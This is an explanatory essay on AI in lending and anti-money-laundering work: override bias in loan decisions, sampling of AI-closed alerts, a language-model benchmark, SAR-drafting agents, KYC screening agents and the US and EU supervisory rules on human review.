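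Kaya and Bogers compared the selection rates of available women and men by dividing the women's rate by the men's. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment by this measure. The ratio was 0.70 for the AI's top suggestions, 0.81 when recruiters worked without them and 0.85 when recruiters looked at them first. If 100 in every 10,000 available men were selected, these ratios would mean 70, 81 and 85 in every 10,000 available women.

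Recruiters chose when to consult the AI, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 is weak evidence that consulting it makes them fairer. The AI's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.71 on the jobs where recruiters looked at them, which implies roughly 0.68 on the rest. The two sets of jobs therefore already differed, which could explain much of the gap.

A comparison within the jobs where recruiters looked at the AI's suggestions is more convincing. The AI's top suggestions had a ratio of 0.71, but the candidates recruiters contacted from its list had a ratio of 0.79, so recruiters seem to have corrected part of its bias. Their own searches afterwards had a ratio of 0.88.

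Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters but let them read whole CVs and look beyond the AI's list. The JRC's participants saw each applicant's gender and nationality but only four other facts, and they were shown no alternatives. These differences may explain why the recruiters did better, but no experiment has isolated their effects here. The ratio also does not adjust for qualifications, and Jobindex does not know who was hired.

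Lu and Zhang's microloan evaluators also treated men and women more equally when they had both a full file and the algorithm's reasons. But more discretion can hurt the applicants it is meant to protect. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a model that flags uncertain predictions and passes those cases to a lender. The lender can approve an applicant whom the model underrated because it lacked data on similar people, or reject one the model would have approved.

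A bank can find out which happens more often by recording the AI's recommendation and the final decision for each applicant, then comparing overrides between groups. Suppose the AI refuses 200 men and 200 women with similar finances, and staff reverse 40 of the men's refusals but only 20 of the women's. The overall override rate of 15 per cent would not show that staff had reversed twice as many refusals for men. The bank would then need to check the reasons for those overrides and, where it made the loan, whether the borrower repaid.

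## Money-laundering alerts: AI triage, drafted reports and the officer who files

Banks now use AI to rank money-laundering alerts, gather evidence, recommend which alerts to close and draft suspicious activity reports (SARs). A compliance officer still decides which reports to file, but at some firms software closes many alerts before anyone sees them. Unlike a lender, which eventually learns whether its borrowers repaid, a bank seldom learns whether it was right to close an alert, because a launderer has no reason to report the mistake.

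### From a flagged deposit to a filed report

Suppose an American café usually deposits about $6,000 in cash a week, and then deposits $9,500 on each of four days. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and people sometimes split large deposits to avoid the report. The bank's monitoring system therefore raises an alert.

A first-line analyst closes the alert or escalates it to a more experienced investigator. If the investigator still finds the deposits suspicious, the compliance officer decides whether to file a SAR. The bank has 30 calendar days to file after first detecting the suspicious activity, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, according to *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025), a paper describing a system for drafting these reports. AI can now help at every stage.

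| Stage | What AI can do | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Score transactions and raise alerts | The monitoring system |
| First review | Rank alerts, gather records, recommend closure or close the alert | An analyst or the software |
| Second review | Summarise evidence, build timelines, trace links between accounts | An investigator |
| Filing | Draft the report's narrative | The compliance officer |

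Most of the work in the second and third rows used to be searching. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) adds that a language model can turn an investigator's plain-language question, such as who else pays into the café's account, into a database query.

The AI might find that there was a street festival near the café that week and recommend closing the alert. The analyst could notice that $38,000 is more than six weeks of the café's usual deposits, a lot for one festival, and ask the owner about it. In September 2026, American regulators confirmed that banks may ask customers about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds, as long as they do not reveal that a SAR exists, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Like the loan officer who telephoned the bakery, the analyst can get information that is not in the file.

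First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO) says its AI agents halve the time it takes to research alerts about fraud, sanctions violations and money laundering (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). The full review would shrink by less than half, because it also includes assessing the evidence. If an investigator spends 60 minutes on research and 30 on assessment, the agents would cut the total from 90 minutes to 60.

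FNBO also wanted more consistency. David Dawson, the bank's anti-money-laundering compliance officer, says in a case study by its software supplier, Verafin, that manual searching can give investigators "variable starting points". That is a good reason to have software gather the evidence, but investigators who all start from the same evidence can all miss the same thing. Suppose a scheme triggers three alerts, each goes to a different investigator, and each investigator has a one-in-ten chance of skipping the court records that would expose it. If they search independently, all three will skip the records in about one in 1,000 such schemes. An agent that cannot search court records will omit them every time, and the investigators will find them only if they look beyond the evidence it gathered.

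### Ten suspicious alerts that nobody reads

Suppose a bank's monitoring system raises 10,000 alerts in a year, of which 200 are truly suspicious. AI closes 6,000 alerts, including ten (5 per cent) of the suspicious ones, and analysts receive the other 4,000. Even if the compliance officer reads every file that investigators send up and personally makes every filing decision, the officer cannot report the ten suspicious alerts that the AI closed, because no person has seen them.

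Closing an alert is therefore a decision not to report the activity. An officer who decides only escalated cases controls what the bank files, but has no say over alerts closed before escalation.

The bank needs to know what share of the suspicious alerts the software closes. Accuracy is a poor measure of this because so few alerts are suspicious. The software was right on 5,990 of the 6,000 alerts it closed, or 99.8 per cent, but software that closed all 10,000 would be right 98 per cent of the time and would never lead to a report.

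It could have staff recheck a random sample of closed alerts for mistakes. If they check 300 of the 6,000, each of the ten suspicious alerts has a 5 per cent chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample misses all ten is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60 per cent, so the check has only about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one.

| Closed alerts rechecked | Share of the 6,000 | Chance of finding at least one of the ten | Time needed at 20 minutes each |
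|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5% | 40% | 100 hours |
| 900 | 15% | 80% | 300 hours |
| 1,550 | 26% | 95% | 517 hours |
| 6,000 | 100% | 100% | 2,000 hours |

These figures assume that the checker recognises every suspicious alert. If the checker recognises only four in five, the chance of finding one in a sample of 300 falls to about a third.

The first two rows match common practice, if a vendor's sales page is right. Bretton AI's *AI-native managed services for AML* says typical outsourcing firms sample 5 to 15 per cent of cases for quality control. Bretton AI sells a competing service and says it applies quality control to every case.

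Finding no errors in a sample of 300 would be reassuring for Allianz's small insurance payments, because an error rate below 1 per cent costs the insurer and its customers little. With the same result for these alerts, there could still be about 58 missed alerts at 95 per cent confidence, more than a quarter of all the suspicious ones.

The bank can get more from the same 100 hours by choosing which alerts to recheck. Suppose the software scores each alert, and eight of the ten mistakes are among the 1,200 closed alerts with the highest scores. Drawing all 300 checks from that group would give about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. But this method would miss any mistakes among the alerts with low scores, so the bank should also check some of those.

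The bank could also put known cases into the queue. It could take 100 past alerts that led to reports, change the identifying details and see how many the software closes. If the software closes five, the estimated miss rate is 5 per cent, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent. This would test the software only on the kinds of crime the bank already recognises. Whenever the bank files a report, it could also reopen the customer's earlier closed alerts to see whether the software had missed the same activity.

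This doesn't mean that people should review every alert. Analysts reviewing all 10,000 would also make mistakes, and if they missed 16 of the 200 suspicious ones, letting the AI close some alerts could be an improvement. The compliance officer can still have authority over these closures by deciding which kinds of alert the software may close, measuring what it misses and withdrawing that permission if necessary. The bank should describe this as authority over a rule, not over individual cases.

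### What vendors measure and what a benchmark found

Bretton AI (2026) describes first-level reviews as repetitive work that AI can automate, but says second-level investigations depend on experienced investigators' judgement. Its Horizon product, announced in February, gives those investigators an AI workspace.

Bretton AI says escalations to enhanced review fell by about 95 per cent at a fast-growing payments firm it does not name. Analysts may have been escalating far too many harmless cases, or the software may now be closing some that it shouldn't. If the number and mix of alerts stayed the same, the cut can be harmless only if no more than about one in 20 of the earlier escalations needed enhanced review. For example, if a firm went from escalating 2,000 cases a year to 100, but 150 needed enhanced review, at least 50 would not get it.

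In a product update, Bretton AI promised customers "fewer alerts that need escalation cleared automatically", which implies that its software had cleared some of these alerts by mistake and might still do so. The update does not give an error rate.

That update concerned screening alerts, which flag customers who may be the same person as someone on a list. They are often easier to close than alerts about unusual deposits, because a different date of birth can rule out a match. Castellum.AI, another vendor, says its agents resolve up to 95 per cent of alerts about sanctions, politically exposed persons and negative news, and cut review time by 83 per cent (Cross, 2026, *Castellum.AI Cuts AML Alert Review by 83%*). Neither figure shows how many alerts the agents resolve correctly, and because the first is a maximum, the usual rate could be much lower.

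Banks often judge their financial crime teams in a similar way, by alerts closed, cases completed and backlog reduced, according to EY, a consultancy. Under those targets, a mistaken closure counts as much as a correct one, so an analyst who accepts every AI recommendation to close an alert will score very well until somebody checks the closed alerts.

*Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) describes L1 AML Bench, which Bretton AI published in December 2026. The benchmark tested 14 language models on 79 first-line investigations. To pass a case, a model had to decide correctly whether to escalate it and produce an accurate record that justified the decision. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43 per cent of cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 37 per cent. All 14 models failed the same 24 cases. The average pass rate was 13 per cent on cases involving ten or more counterparties.

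Across all attempts, models matched the human analysts' decisions 65 per cent of the time, but only 28 per cent of attempts both matched the decision and met the standard for the record. The record was therefore inadequate in more than half of the attempts with a matching decision. A reviewer who reads only the model's explanation might reject a correct closure or, worse, learn to ignore weak explanations because the decisions are often right.

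The pass rate covers both the decision and the record, so Randall is wrong to conclude from it that "at best, AI catches less than half" of suspicious cases. The more relevant finding is that eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they escalated harmless cases. For 11 of the 14, at least 70 per cent of the wrong decisions came from poor judgement rather than errors in the data.

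The benchmark is limited evidence about banks. It has only 79 cases, so the six-percentage-point gap between Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 is about five cases. The test compares models with analysts, who can also be wrong. Bretton AI benefits if general-purpose models look inadequate on their own, because it sells a service built around them.

The benchmark also did not test the copilot model, since no analyst saw a model's recommendation before deciding. There appears to be no published study of how often analysts agree with AI closures or catch mistaken ones. The lending experiments suggest that seeing an algorithm's reasons can help people judge when to override it, but analysts can use those reasons only on alerts that the software leaves open.

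### A drafted report and the investigators who rated it

The narrative in a suspicious activity report explains who did what, when, where and how. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that receives these reports, estimates that the final stages of preparing one take between 25 and 315 minutes, according to Naik and colleagues. Naik's team first tried giving case data directly to language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models did reasonably well on simple cases, but on complex ones they invented interactions and transactions, even when told not to add anything. Checking and correcting the drafts took as much time as the models had saved.

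Those models are now old, and current ones probably invent less. Naik and colleagues responded by dividing the work among several agents, which is still a common approach. Their system, Co-Investigator AI, would handle the café case roughly as follows.

1. Software turns the alert, the transactions and the customer's details into structured summaries. A privacy filter masks names and other sensitive data before they reach an outside language model.
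2. A crime-type agent looks for warning signs and uses models built from decision trees to estimate which crimes the case might involve.
3. A planning agent chooses which specialist agents to run. They cover payment volumes, risky countries, unusual locations, customers' messages and several other subjects.
4. Another agent searches news, sanctions lists and other outside sources.
5. A narrative agent combines the findings into a draft, and the system restores the masked names.
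6. A validation agent checks the draft's amounts, dates and identities against the structured data and the specialist agents' findings.
7. An investigator edits the draft, and the system uses the corrections to improve later versions.

To avoid an "approve-and-go" design, Naik and colleagues expect the investigator to refine an incomplete draft, which requires more engagement than signing a finished one. But an investigator with 40 other cases may mistake the draft for a finished one, and the paper describes nothing that would stop them from approving it unchanged.

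Like the audit agent in Allianz's claims system, the validation agent can catch a narrative that doesn't match the data, but not a mistake made in an earlier step. If the first step drops one of the café's four deposits, the specialist agents will work with a total of $28,500 instead of $38,000. The narrative will repeat that total, and the validation agent will confirm it. An investigator can find the missing deposit only by checking the account itself.

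The choice of crime type can also keep evidence out of the report. If the crime-type agent classifies the café's activity as split cash deposits, the planning agent may not run the agent that reads customers' messages. The otherwise accurate draft would then omit a message in which the owner mentions a threatening lender.

The team evaluated the drafts in two ways. Before deployment, it compared them with narratives written by investigators, using fixed rules and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to score how closely they matched. The paper reports "consistently high-quality scores" but does not give the numbers. A draft also scores higher under this method if it leaves out whatever the investigators left out.

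Six experienced investigators from a global financial technology company rated the drafts from 1 to 5. The average was 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. Naik and colleagues divided these averages by five and concluded that the drafts were 70 per cent complete on average and saved investigators around 61 per cent of their time.

The ratings do not support that conclusion, because nobody timed the investigators or counted the missing facts. Dividing by five also inflates the percentages, since a draft that everyone gave the lowest rating would score 20 per cent. If a rating of 1 counted as zero and 5 as 100 per cent, the scores would be 63 and about 52 per cent. The 3.06 rating shows only that investigators placed the time savings near the middle of the scale, not that the drafts cut 61 per cent, or more than three hours, from a 315-minute report.

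The "perfect accuracy" the paper reports for detecting unusual locations is also an average rating, of 5 out of 5. The paper doesn't give the number of drafts, so this score could be based on a few cases.

The evaluation did not measure several things that matter more to a compliance officer: how many false statements the drafts contained, how many survived the investigators' editing, and whether investigators with a draft wrote better reports than those without one. It also did not measure whether a draft changed the decision to file. A fluent account of why the café's deposits are suspicious might make filing the default choice. A bank could test this by randomly giving investigators a draft, the evidence alone, or two short drafts, one arguing for filing and the other for closing the case.

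A draft can contain false statements even when no language model wrote it. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes an experimental monitoring system that drafted parts of reports from a template. The template worked when an alert rested on specific payments, but when an alert rested only on an overall indicator, such as total volume, it produced "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)", which implied evidence that did not exist. The developers fixed this by writing separate text for each kind of alert. An attentive investigator would probably have noticed the zero, but a language model could have made the same mistake in a smooth sentence about "related payments", which would be much harder to spot.

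### Screening agents and the decisions reserved for people

Banks also have to check customers before opening their accounts, a process called "know your customer" (KYC). On 5 May 2026, Anthropic released ten agents for financial work (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Unveils AI Agents to Field Financial Services Tasks*, 2026). One of them is a KYC screener. According to the identity verification company Persona (2026), it extracts data from the customer's documents, compares them with the firm's rules, screens the people named in them, and sends exceptions to a compliance file for human review.

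Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* says that users review and approve the agents' work before it "goes to a client, gets filed, or is acted on". Taken literally, this includes opening an account for a customer the screener has passed. But the screener packages only escalations for the compliance team, and a firm can run it autonomously every night with a log of every action. A firm could arguably comply with Anthropic's description by approving a batch of 500 passed customers with one click, so whether a person considers each customer depends on how the firm sets up the approval.

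Sardine, which sells a competing product, points out that the screener has no case management system and does not monitor customers after they join. Anthropic presents its agents as templates for firms to adapt to their own risk policies and approval flows, so it seems fair to judge each bank's finished setup rather than the template.

The day before that launch, the banking software company FIS (2026) announced a Financial Crimes AI Agent built with Anthropic. When a case opens, the agent gathers evidence from the bank's systems, compares the activity with known patterns of crime, and brings the highest-risk cases to an investigator. BMO and Amalgamated Bank were the first banks involved in developing it, and FIS planned to offer it more widely in the second half of 2026.

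Jonathan Pelosi, Anthropic's head of financial services, says in the announcement that "every decision stays with the investigator". If the agent brings investigators only the highest-risk cases, this could still be accurate as long as they review the others, perhaps later and more quickly, rather than leaving software to close them. The announcement also includes a promise to reduce false positives, meaning harmless activity flagged as suspicious, which can also involve choosing whether software or an investigator closes a case.

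FIS lists cost per case, low-value manual work and review time as the three measures for evaluating the agent. An agent could improve on all three while missing more crime, so a bank that adopts it should also measure the share of suspicious cases that the agent ranks too low to get proper attention.

Sardine's *The Agentic Oversight Framework* proposes a stricter arrangement in which a person approves every review by an AI agent. It compares this to the "four eyes" principle in banking, under which two people review and approve a decision. The comparison slightly overstates the safeguard, since only one of the two reviewers is a person. The arrangement also brings back the risk of nominal approval. At five seconds each, analysts could approve all 6,000 closures in the earlier example in just over eight hours.

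| Tool or proposal | What the AI does | What its maker reserves for people |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's KYC screener | Checks documents, applies rules, packages escalations | Approval before the work is filed or acted on |
| FIS's Financial Crimes AI Agent | Gathers evidence and surfaces the highest-risk cases | "Every decision" |
| Bretton AI's agents | Complete first-level alert reviews | Second-level investigations |
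| Co-Investigator AI | Drafts SAR narratives | Editing and final validation |
| Sardine's framework | Reviews customers and screening alerts | Approval of every review |

Bretton AI is the most open about where people stop reviewing individual alerts. The other descriptions give people a larger role, but the protection this provides in practice depends on whether anyone examines the cases the AI classifies as harmless.

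### What supervisors expect

American rules make the bank responsible for its anti-money-laundering programme but do not specify who must close an alert. In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a major rewrite of these rules. Banks would have to direct more attention and resources to higher-risk customers and activities than to lower-risk ones, and supervisors would concentrate on significant or systemic failures. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in the proposal, wants the rules to "explicitly permit financial institutions to de-prioritize lower risks".

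This would make it easier to justify closing low-risk alerts automatically. Ten misses among 10,000 alerts would probably not count as a systemic failure. But a fault that closed every alert about a certain kind of business might well count as one, even if it affected a similar number of alerts, so a bank would need to look for patterns in its mistakes as well as count them.

The proposal also encourages banks to use AI, and includes machine learning and generative AI among the innovations firms should consider, according to Morrison Foerster (2026). Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions* adds that FinCEN's director would consider a firm's use of AI when deciding whether to pursue or support a significant enforcement action. Firms would get credit for innovation with "demonstrable outputs", a phrase quoted in Paul Weiss' *FinCEN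 Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*. That condition is sensible, but a bank can show the reports it filed much more easily than it can count those it missed.

A 2021 law requires that the duty to establish, maintain and enforce the programme remain with people in the United States whom regulators can reach. The proposal would also require a compliance officer based in the country. These rules make somebody answerable for the system but do not require a person to look at each alert.

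The comment period ended on 9 June. The Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other banking regulators in April, issued a matching proposal in July. Morrison Foerster still described the rules as proposals in late October. FinCEN's rule would take effect 12 months after the final version is issued. In November, FinCEN proposed new rules on customer due diligence, according to FDIC (2026), so the requirements KYC agents check may change too.

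Separate guidance covers the risks of the models themselves. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, introduced a revised version of this guidance in April and withdrew a 2021 statement specific to anti-money-laundering systems. The revised guidance covers the testing, validation and monitoring of models that use statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. It excludes simple rules. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the ground that they are new and changing quickly.

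The guidance does not cover the rule that flagged the café's deposits, but it does cover a statistical model that ranks the alert. It does not cover a language model agent that reads the evidence and recommends closing the alert, although this agent may have the most influence on the outcome. A bank can still choose to apply the same principles to the agent, and would be wise to. Even where the guidance applies, the OCC says it sets no enforceable standards. The regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

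FinCEN still enforces the reporting duty. In August 2026, it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, its largest penalty against a broker. A bank therefore cannot assume that the lighter guidance on models will excuse a failure to report.

In the European Union, the new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) in Frankfurt will directly supervise about 40 high-risk cross-border firms and coordinate national supervisors for the rest. Direct supervision is due to begin in 2028. *Alert Adjudication AMLA Intelligence Brief* (2026), from the screening-tool vendor Sayari, says supervision starts in July 2026, which is misleading for the 40 firms. AMLA will be able to inspect these firms, demand data and issue binding decisions, so it could ask for closed alerts as well as filed reports.

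The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, is more explicit about human involvement than the American proposal. It lets firms use AI to make decisions, but requires meaningful human intervention when a firm accepts or refuses a customer, ends the relationship, or changes how closely it checks the customer. Those decisions would cover much of what a KYC screener prepares. Closing an alert is not on the list, so a bank might need a person to approve the café as a customer but not to dismiss the alert about its deposits.
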